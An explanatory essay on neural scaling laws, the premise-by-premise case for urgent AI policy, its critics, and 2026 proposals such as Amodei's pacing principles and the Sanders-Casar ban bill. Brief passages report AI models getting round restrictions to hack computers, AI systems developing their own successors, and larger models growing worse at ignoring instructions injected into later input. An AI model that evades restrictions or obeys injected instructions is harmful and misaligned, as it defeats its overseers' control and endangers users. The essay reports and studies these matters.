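# Scaling-Law Projections as a Case for Urgent AI Policy, and the Objection from Present Failures

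## Scaling laws and the argument for urgent policy built on them

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate how well an AI model predicts text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Engineers use them to plan expensive training runs. Since the early 2020s they have also influenced policy debates, because they seem to offer a numerical forecast. Advocates of urgent policy argue that if AI systems improve regularly as their inputs grow, and the inputs keep growing, much stronger systems may arrive before governments have rules or institutions ready for them, so preparation should start now.

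Critics point out that current systems fail at tasks a child can do, and conclude that the forecast is a poor reason to devote public money and attention to the issue. This dispute mixes the question of whether a forecast is sound with the question of whether a policy is wise, and people often answer one when asked the other. A sound forecast is not enough to justify a policy, which also depends on what it costs and how well it is designed. An inexpensive precaution can be justified even when the forecast is doubtful.

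### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. The model reads text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, it processes an enormous body of text and at every point assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. People don't need to label the data, because the correct prediction is already in the text.

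Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values being better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the usual estimate is:

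C = 6ND

The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for every token.

### The formula

Kaplan and colleagues wrote the forerunner of today's formulas. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, provided that the other two were not limiting performance. Under a power law, each doubling of an input multiplies the loss by the same factor. For parameters the factor was 0.95, a 5% reduction. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. They added that the trend had to level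 off eventually, since nobody can predict natural language perfectly, and that their equations contradicted each other if extended far enough.

Two years later a team at DeepMind built the levelling-off into the formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this to the results:

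L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Both penalties shrink as N and D grow, but neither reaches zero. Enlarging the model without adding data soon stops helping much, because the data penalty stays the same. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

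The two papers gave very different advice on how to use additional compute. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about three, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an existing DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation. Loss still fell smoothly with scale, but the earlier advice on how to divide compute between model size and data was badly wrong.

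The ratio of 20 is only a rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often deliberately far exceed it, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

### A worked example

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a model-size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a loss of about 1.94. The training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

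Multiplying both inputs by ten, to 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, takes a hundred times the compute by the rule C = 6ND. The penalties fall to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss falls to about 1.81.

A hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by about 6%, which halved the gap between the model's loss and the floor. Both figures are accurate, so people can play scaling down or up by choosing which one to quote. Kaplan and colleagues thought that distance from the floor was the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might bring a large improvement in quality. The larger model gives the correct next token a probability of about 16% (as a geometric average), compared with 14% for the smaller model and about 18% for a perfect model of this text.

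The next hundredfold increase would again halve the distance, taking the loss only from 1.81 to 1.75. Diminishing returns are part of the law.

### How firm the constants are

The formula has held up well, but the published constants less so. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's figures. The published fit did not match those points. One cause was rounding. The exponent b was 0.2849, and printing it as 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes. The other was that the fitting program stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also made the published error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

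The worked example comes out as follows under each set of constants.

| Constants | Floor E | Loss at 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss at ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.69 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The direction and rough size of the fall still hold, but the floor is less certain. Estimates of it range from 1.69 to 1.82, a spread about as wide as the whole gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. The printed constants give the larger model a loss slightly below the floor that Besiroglu and colleagues estimate. A further refit, in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), puts the floor between 1.76 and 1.79. The formula's constants are hard to determine in general. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of extrapolation methods, found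 that the formula predicts loss better than a plain power law but can fit the data well without recovering the true constants. *Skaling* (2026) traces much of the formula's error in far extrapolation to the poorly determined floor. A fitting method that leaves out the floor reduced that error from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another. These errors are small by most standards, but the fall in the worked example is only 6%.

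The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data has held up better. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, differing by up to 15.2%, but that all three gave a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. However, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of the three procedures that Hoffmann and colleagues used.

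### What a policymaker can take from it

A policymaker can learn from the formula that larger training runs have reduced loss at a known and steeply rising cost, and that developers can estimate the result of a run before they pay for it. Researchers have found no sign that this improvement stops suddenly within the range they have tested.

The scaling law contains no dates, so predicting when a model will reach a given loss requires a separate guess about how fast N and D will grow. The law covers only pretraining, leaving out later training and inference compute, the computing power a finished model uses to reason at length before it answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that improvements come increasingly from these later techniques. The law's numbers also depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 1.81 on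 one company's data is hard to compare with a loss of 1.81 on another's.

Loss is also an average. A model whose average improves smoothly "may still fail catastrophically on rare safety-critical cases" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), which are the cases a safety regulator cares about.

Most important, the formula does not predict what a model can do. Chinchilla and Gopher show how loosely loss is connected to ability. With the printed constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of about 1.99 and Chinchilla 1.94. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while Gopher averaged 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. But Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Those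 gaps were a few points and may be noise, but nobody could have predicted from the two loss figures which subjects would improve.

### The argument for urgency

Put as premises, the case for acting early runs like this:

1. Loss premise: loss falls predictably as parameters, data and training compute grow.
2. Ability premise: lower loss brings new abilities on actual tasks.
3. Input premise: developers will keep increasing the inputs.
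4. Danger premise: abilities that could cause serious harm may therefore arrive within years.
5. Lead-time premise: rules and institutions take years to build.
6. Cost premise: being unprepared costs more than preparing too early.

If all six hold, governments should begin before the dangerous systems exist. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains nearly all of this argument. It focuses on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It argues that an effective regulatory regime takes a long time to establish while AI advances quickly, and that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action.

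The loss premise is the best supported of the six, for the reasons already given. The argument depends far more on the ability premise, which has much less evidence behind it. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about, and suggested that a smooth curve might hide large qualitative changes. Anderljung and colleagues grant that loss is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task, and they treat this as a reason for regulation, because if nobody can say when a dangerous ability will appear, somebody ought to be looking for it. That is a reasonable argument for inspection, but it also makes the premise hard to test. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls with compute, from the strong one, that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as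 loss falls. An experiment could refute the weak hypothesis, but none can refute the strong one until someone names the ability and the scale in advance. (The teaching text *Scaling* uses the same labels differently. Its strong hypothesis is that enlarging current designs is enough to reach transformative AI, and its weak one is that scale will account for most of the progress but some better algorithms will also be needed.) *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting task performance from scale as a challenge, and researchers dispute whether abilities emerge suddenly at all.

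The input premise is more about money, chips, electricity and text than about AI research. The formula makes this premise harder to meet, because each further reduction in loss of the same size takes more compute than the last. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, some 22,000 times Chinchilla's compute. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that hardware and software must keep getting more useful computation from the same physical resources, or the cost will become unbearable. Bengio and colleagues report hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment, but still consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate by 2030.

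The danger premise is inferred from the loss, ability and input premises. It needs only "may", which is easier to defend than "will". In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about dangers such as models helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or carrying out destructive cyberattacks, and they judged that no deployed model could yet do such things on the scale they feared. By early 2026 this was less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, though the tests did not show that they would. This evidence comes from examining finished models, so a person can accept the danger premise because of it, or because of trends in measured performance, without trusting any formula about loss.

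The lead-time and cost premises are not claims about what AI can do. The lead-time premise is about governments, and few people on either side dispute it. Nearly three years after Anderljung and colleagues called for standards and oversight, Bengio and colleagues wrote that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

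The forecast supports urgent policy only if acting too early would do less harm than acting too late. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. They do not say which mistake is worse. Anderljung and colleagues lean towards acting, but they also worry about overregulation. They suggested exempting all models below their example compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, to spare small and academic developers. The premise is also much more plausible for some measures than for others. If the forecast proves wrong, asking developers to report large training runs would do little harm, whereas requiring a licence to train a model could do a great deal.

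### The critique, step by step

The critique starts from the fact that current systems fail at elementary tasks that most people can do without training. Bengio and colleagues give counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in a longer piece of work as examples, and they note that the same systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science. Researchers call this uneven profile jaggedness. It casts doubt on the ability premise, because loss has fallen a long way and one would have expected the easy abilities to come first. It does not refute the premise, which is that new abilities will appear, not that they will appear in a particular order.

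The critics then argue that these failures are more than slips and reveal capability gaps, meaning abilities that the systems lack or have only unreliably. A standard example, which *Scaling* repeats, is the "reversal curse", in which language models that had learned from their training text that A is B failed to learn that B is A. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France but cannot say what the capital of France is seems to be missing something more basic than a forgotten name. The critics are again attacking the ability premise, now by claiming that lower loss can come from storing more patterns without the understanding that people assume lies behind them. Their argument also counts against the danger premise if serious harm requires the missing ability. The example dates from 2023 and 2024, which is old for this field, and one has to check any particular failure against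 current systems before basing an argument on it.

The claim that scaling has not removed these gaps makes the critique an objection to a forecast rather than a complaint about today's products. Without it, a supporter of urgency can answer that the next model will do better. The claim challenges the ability premise, but it is empirical and could stop being true as new models are released. Critics who say that further scaling will leave the gaps in place are also extrapolating from past models to future ones, which is what they object to.

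From these steps the critics conclude that the projections are weakly grounded, which challenges only the danger premise. The critics do not deny the loss premise, that loss falls with scale. Those who doubt the input premise argue instead from shortages. *Scaling*, for example, reports an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The critics' conclusion also does not show that dangerous systems are far away. Weakly grounded projections could be wrong in either direction, so the critics need a further reason to think that the true date is later.

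The last step in the critique is that acting on the projections takes money and officials' attention, and delays or prevents useful products. This challenges the cost premise independently of the rest of the critique. Someone who fully accepted the loss, ability, input and danger premises could still hold that a given law would do more harm than it prevented.

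## Who makes the argument, who criticises it, and what each asks for

Few authors defend all six premises. Some base their case on growing inputs, others on AI's usefulness in research or on damage that AI systems have already done. Their requests range from a register of large training runs to a permanent ban on certain systems, and they differ in how firmly they commit to a date.

### "Will" and "may"

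The forecast has a strong form, that AI systems with a stated ability will exist by a stated year, and a weak form, that they may exist by then and the chance is high enough to justify preparing now. (These differ from Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's strong and weak scaling hypotheses, which are about what scale produces rather than when.) If the year passes without such systems, the strong form was wrong, but the weak form isn't refuted. To refute it, a critic has to show that the chance was always tiny or that the preparation isn't worthwhile. But the weak form commits its supporters to very little until they say how likely the systems are by that year and what they want done about them.

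Most of the policy writing uses the weak form of the argument. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours (2025) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general rather than narrow ability, could arrive by 2030, but conceded a good chance that it would not. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most people should consider a broad spread of possible dates, rather than hold short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree so much.

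Elon Musk came close to the strong form when he said he expected AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet against him. Sceptics use the strong form too. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a flat prediction in its title and supports it partly with AI's poor scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two puzzle tests that people find easy. The prediction still has three years to run, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, has since verified scores of about 98% on ARC-AGI, the older test, so poor scores there no longer support it.

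### Three papers that make the argument

Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, give no date. They thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous enough to need regulation. They claim little more than this in their appendix on scaling, where they concede that loss is a poor guide to performance on any single task. They also note that larger models did worse on some tasks, though still larger ones reversed part of this decline, and they cite research suggesting that developers cannot sustain the current growth in scale. Because they hedge the ability and input premises so heavily, their argument depends mainly on the danger and lead-time premises.

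They want governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report on frontier models, and enforce the standards through a supervisory authority or perhaps licences. They want developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, let outside experts examine them, and keep monitoring them afterwards. They also suggest avoiding large jumps in ability between model generations, an early version of the proposals to slow development that became prominent in 2026. They worry that licences could concentrate power in a few companies, that governments could abuse their new authority, and that regulators who depend on industry expertise could come to serve industry's interests. The last worry also applies to their own proposals, because several of them work in the industry.

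A year later, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues, 2024) put numbers on the input premise. It reported that investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these increase effective training compute roughly tenfold a year. The paper also reported that technology companies had enough cash to make their training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. If spending keeps tripling, it grows a hundredfold in a little over four years and a thousandfold in a little over six, so company cash alone could sustain the trend until somewhere between 2028 and 2030.

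The paper makes a weak form of the scaling argument and contains no loss curve. It begins by granting that deep learning systems lack important abilities and that nobody knows how long it will take to develop them, which is most of what the critics say about present failures. It concludes only that AI systems better than people in many critical domains may arrive in "the current decade or the next", which means any time up to 2039.

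The cost premise does most of the work. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation", and they infer this from the scale of the possible harm, without estimating what the preparation would cost. That is a serious gap, because they ask for a lot:

- Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By the authors' estimate, only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.
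- National institutions should have expert staff, far more money and the authority to act quickly, with rules that tighten automatically as AI reaches set milestones.
- Developers should register frontier models, report incidents, and give outside auditors extensive access from the start of development.
- Governments should be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

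They also want developers to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, familiar from aviation and medical devices, that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits. They point out that this is easier for a system with limited abilities, so the duty should be easier to meet if the critics turn out to be right. This is a good answer to doubts about the forecast, but it is incomplete because, as they also say, current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out. Even the developer of a harmless model might therefore struggle to prove its case.

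MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, start from research instead of training runs. They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. They calculate that AI's total "cognitive labour" is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. To get this figure, they compare a combined 25-fold yearly rise in training compute, inference compute and algorithmic efficiency with a rise of about 4% a year in the number of human researchers. A 25-fold rise is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%.

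Even if AI does a negligible share of the world's research at first, growth of 25-fold a year would close the gap within years. An AI research effort one millionth the size of the human one would catch up in a little over four years, and one a billionth the size in about six and a half. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether the growth continues and whether more computing amounts to more research.

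When they announced the paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill said that once AI could meaningfully substitute for human researchers, very rapid technological development would follow even if compute soon stopped growing and algorithms improved more slowly. That makes the input premise less important, but the argument then depends heavily on the ability premise, which they assume by saying "once".

They ask for preparation. They expect people to face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, forced by new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, races for resources in space and questions about the moral status of digital beings. They argue that people cannot always leave these decisions to future AI systems. One of their proposals is to obtain helpful superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) earlier and get decision-makers to use it, provided that this does not increase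 other catastrophic risks. Others ask for a pause based on a similar projection.

### Fodor's critique and an author's reply

James Fodor, a researcher in cognitive science, criticised this reasoning in 2025. He thought the 500-fold comparison unfair because it includes every gain in computing power and software for AI researchers, but only the number of human researchers, ignoring the computers they use. In a later exchange, recorded in *All of James Fodor's Comments + Replies*, he added that if compute helps an AI researcher analyse data and run experiments, it helps a human one too. A commenter replied that extra compute can turn directly into extra AI researchers, while people take decades to raise and train. That seems right, and it supports the direction of the claim, though not the figure of 500.

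Fodor also denied that the components of the growth rate are independent. If algorithms stop improving, investors will probably buy less compute, and the growth rates will fall together. The same doubt applies to the tenfold figure that follows from Bengio and Hinton's numbers. He pointed to the cost of genome sequencing as a warning, since it fell very quickly and then much more slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse had argued that AI might keep improving itself through better software even without more compute, but Fodor found that their evidence came from four narrow fields, including computer vision and solving certain mathematical problems, none of them as broad as AI research.

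Fodor disputed the ability premise, arguing that MacAskill and Moorhouse inferred research ability from scores on standard tests (benchmarks) without showing that the scores carry over to other work. A model may have seen the questions in training, or may reach the right answers through superficial patterns. He also cited a large survey of workers in 11 Danish occupations, which found that language models had so far changed earnings and hours by less than 1%. He expected their effects to take decades.

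Parts of Fodor's criticism are now out of date. He knew of no case in which language models had significantly accelerated science, and he later took OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a sign of massively diminishing returns. A commenter replied that the computing power for a much larger model did not exist yet, and considerably stronger models followed in 2026. Fodor's objections to the 500-fold comparison do not depend on either claim.

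One of the paper's two authors replied to the critique, arguing that the trends have already held across many orders of magnitude, so anyone who knew only the trends should expect that they might continue much further. But the author conceded that benchmark scores need not carry over to real work, and thought short timelines less likely than they had seemed six months or a year earlier. The author put the chance of an explosive improvement through software alone at perhaps 40%. Bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the whole job speeds up by no more than 25%, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before.

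The author also denied that the paper forecasts AGI by 2030. Fodor had taken it to claim that models would outdo the best human researchers within five years, so he was partly attacking a stronger claim than the author defended. They still disagreed about the probability of what the paper says "may" happen.

Fodor recommends no particular policy in his critique. In an older comment, he doubted that research on making AGI safe would achieve much, arguing that controlling a technology requires understanding it well enough to build it, though he admitted that this was not decisive. Someone who agreed with him could still want developers to report their training runs.

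Many researchers share his doubts about scaling. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This is evidence against the strong form of the ability premise, and it shows that the strong form is not a consensus view. It has less bearing on the weak form, because a system can help someone build a weapon without being generally intelligent, and because developers do not rely on scaling alone.

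### From loss curves to AI-assisted research

By late 2026, prominent calls for urgent action relied much less on loss curves. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, relied more on AI's growing role in AI research and on recent incidents. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did the same in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the lead-time premise by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

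The September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop more capable successors. He writes that today's systems cannot produce the next generation by themselves, but that AI "may be capable of it in the near future" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches).

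This evidence changes the argument because progress could accelerate without larger training runs if AI does part of the research. The ability premise then narrows to the question of whether AI can do AI research, which people can study in existing systems. Incidents support the danger premise without any forecast. But the companies hold most of the information about how much of their research AI does.

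The input premise also changes when the forecaster decides how much compute to buy. Growth in inputs is partly a choice, and a law could alter it. Amodei, for example, announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that commercial racing makes matters worse. But he objects to the industry policing itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown.

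Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knew the original date and only it decides when the work is ready. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. These are good reasons to give a voluntary pause little credit, though they are not evidence against the forecast. They strengthen the case for outside inspection, which Amodei also proposes.

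### A proposed ban and a sceptic who opposes it

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, cites no scaling law. The sponsors argue that AI models have got round restrictions to hack into computers, have created new viruses and can automate research on smarter AI, while companies keep investing hundreds of billions of dollars.

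*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, a Common Dreams report on Amodei's second essay, quotes Casar's response that slowing down is not enough. The two plans differ as follows.

| | Amodei's principles | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developing advanced models | Continues, subject to risk assessments and safety thresholds | Stops until a new federal body has rules and reviews in place |
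| Releasing them | Government can block models that it judges unsafe after independent tests | Developers need federal approval |
| AI that develops its successors | A possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help | An immediate halt to AI that develops new AI in place of people |
| Superintelligence | No ban | A permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison for violations |
| Oversight | Independent evaluators inside companies | A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence |

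The case for the bill's permanent ban depends little on when superintelligence arrives. If the sceptics are right that it is decades away, the ban would forbid nothing that exists in the meantime, though it could still deter research. The pause has immediate drawbacks because it would stop work that companies are doing now, so the case for it depends on AI becoming dangerous soon.

The ban's wording is also a problem. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Current systems have uneven abilities, so a model might outdo people on most professional exams and still fail at elementary tasks. Whether it met the first part of the definition would depend on how officials counted domains.

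The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposes such restraint, although he expects AI to have large effects. Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* that he told the United Nations AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" and that he would encourage superintelligence rather than restrain it.

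Marcus is sceptical of the projections and wants more regulation than Trump does. He had offered to bet against AGI by 2029, and *Expansión* reported in September 2026 that he disputed the claim that OpenAI's newest model was AGI. Yet Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, finds much to like in the bill. He sees arguments for and against a pause and thinks a temporary one may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment. He also wants an AI agency, as he told the US Senate in 2023. He rejects a permanent ban imposed by the United States alone.

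This is consistent, because an agency with expert staff could help find out whether the projections are right, and it could change its rules if they were wrong. A permanent ban would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

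## Whether a falling loss predicts new abilities

The argument for urgency depends on the ability premise, that lower loss brings new abilities on actual tasks, because predicting text well is harmless in itself. Nearly all researchers accept that models with lower loss have generally been more capable, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict which abilities a model will gain, and at what loss. A forecaster who names an ability and a year has to be able to predict this, but it takes much less foresight to say only that dangerous abilities may arrive.

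### How a smooth curve can hide a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p^10. Raising its accuracy per step from 80% to 95% increases its success rate on the whole task from about 11% to about 60%.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Success on all ten steps |
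|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss falls gradually down the table, but success on the whole task stays close to zero for three rows and then rises sharply. The only change from row to row is that the model makes fewer mistakes per step. Real tasks are often more forgiving, since a model can sometimes detect and correct its mistakes.

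A score can also stay flat while the loss falls, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model raised the probability it gives those tokens from 5% to 61%, its loss on them would fall from 3 to 0.5, but this would lower its overall loss by only 0.00025. The hundredfold increase in compute in the Chinchilla example lowered the loss by about 0.13, some 500 times as much, and the loss could fall that far without any gain in arithmetic.

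Multiple-choice tests also make performance harder to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models give to the wrong options. For example, one model might give the right option a probability of 10% and the strongest wrong option 8%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option twice the probability.

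### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody can therefore predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the examples of arithmetic, college-level exams and working out a word's intended meaning. On all of them, models did no better than guessing until their training compute passed a certain level. Some prompting methods were also emergent, helping only large models.

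These jumps were a problem for anyone who wanted to forecast from scaling laws, and they alarmed people worried about sudden dangerous abilities. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. A metric that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, or that multiplies many probabilities together, can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that larger models do perform better, but that there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts.

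The paper's argument clearly holds for cases like the ten-step task. If an examiner counts correct steps instead of completed tasks, the jump disappears. But that doesn't help someone who cares about completed tasks foresee the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper gives no way to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. Sometimes the task also determines which metric to use. A person using a model to break into a computer network may gain nothing from nine correct steps out of ten, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters.

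*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps that remain when the metric is changed. The researchers tested models at intermediate stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures: the probability a model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in a model's probabilities. All three measures improved abruptly once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by loss instead of model size, so that an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss but present in models with lower loss.

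That result supports the ability premise but makes it less useful for forecasting. If it holds, low loss does bring new abilities, but researchers can locate the threshold only after some model has crossed it. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an ability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), an overview of the debate, quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning (a model's use of examples in the prompt). Even if they are right, a regulator would still have to deal with what that combination can do.

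### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A model's score on a task can even fall as its loss falls. A model trained to predict what people write gets better at producing the usual continuation, which for some tasks is the wrong answer.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks, which they report in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions after testing them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind with training compute from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They also had people check a sample of the answers marked as correct, and agreement was between 98% and 100% for every winning task.

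In one winning task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones were more likely to correct it. In another, the prompt redefines π as 462 and includes a question that depends on the new meaning. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They attribute the results on other tasks to bad reasoning that models imitate from their training text, an easier task that distracts from the real one, or correct but misleading examples in the prompt.

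Many of these trends didn't last. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tried the contest's tasks, released earlier that year, on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then rose again as models grew, and on the remaining one they rose throughout. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a medium-sized model has learned the distracting task while a large one has also learned to ignore it.

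Changing the prompt could also get rid of a decline, as using a larger model could. Adding one worked example turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. When the example also included the reasoning, models of every size scored almost perfectly on a task about drawing a logical inference from a false conclusion.

A critic who had extended the downward curves would have been wrong about most of these tasks within a fivefold increase in compute. But on several tasks the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, and on some even the best score was close to guessing. McKenzie and colleagues also found the reverse pattern in their prompt-injection task, where models are told to ignore any instructions in later input. As models grew, they first got better at this and then got worse, which is worrying for a safety property.

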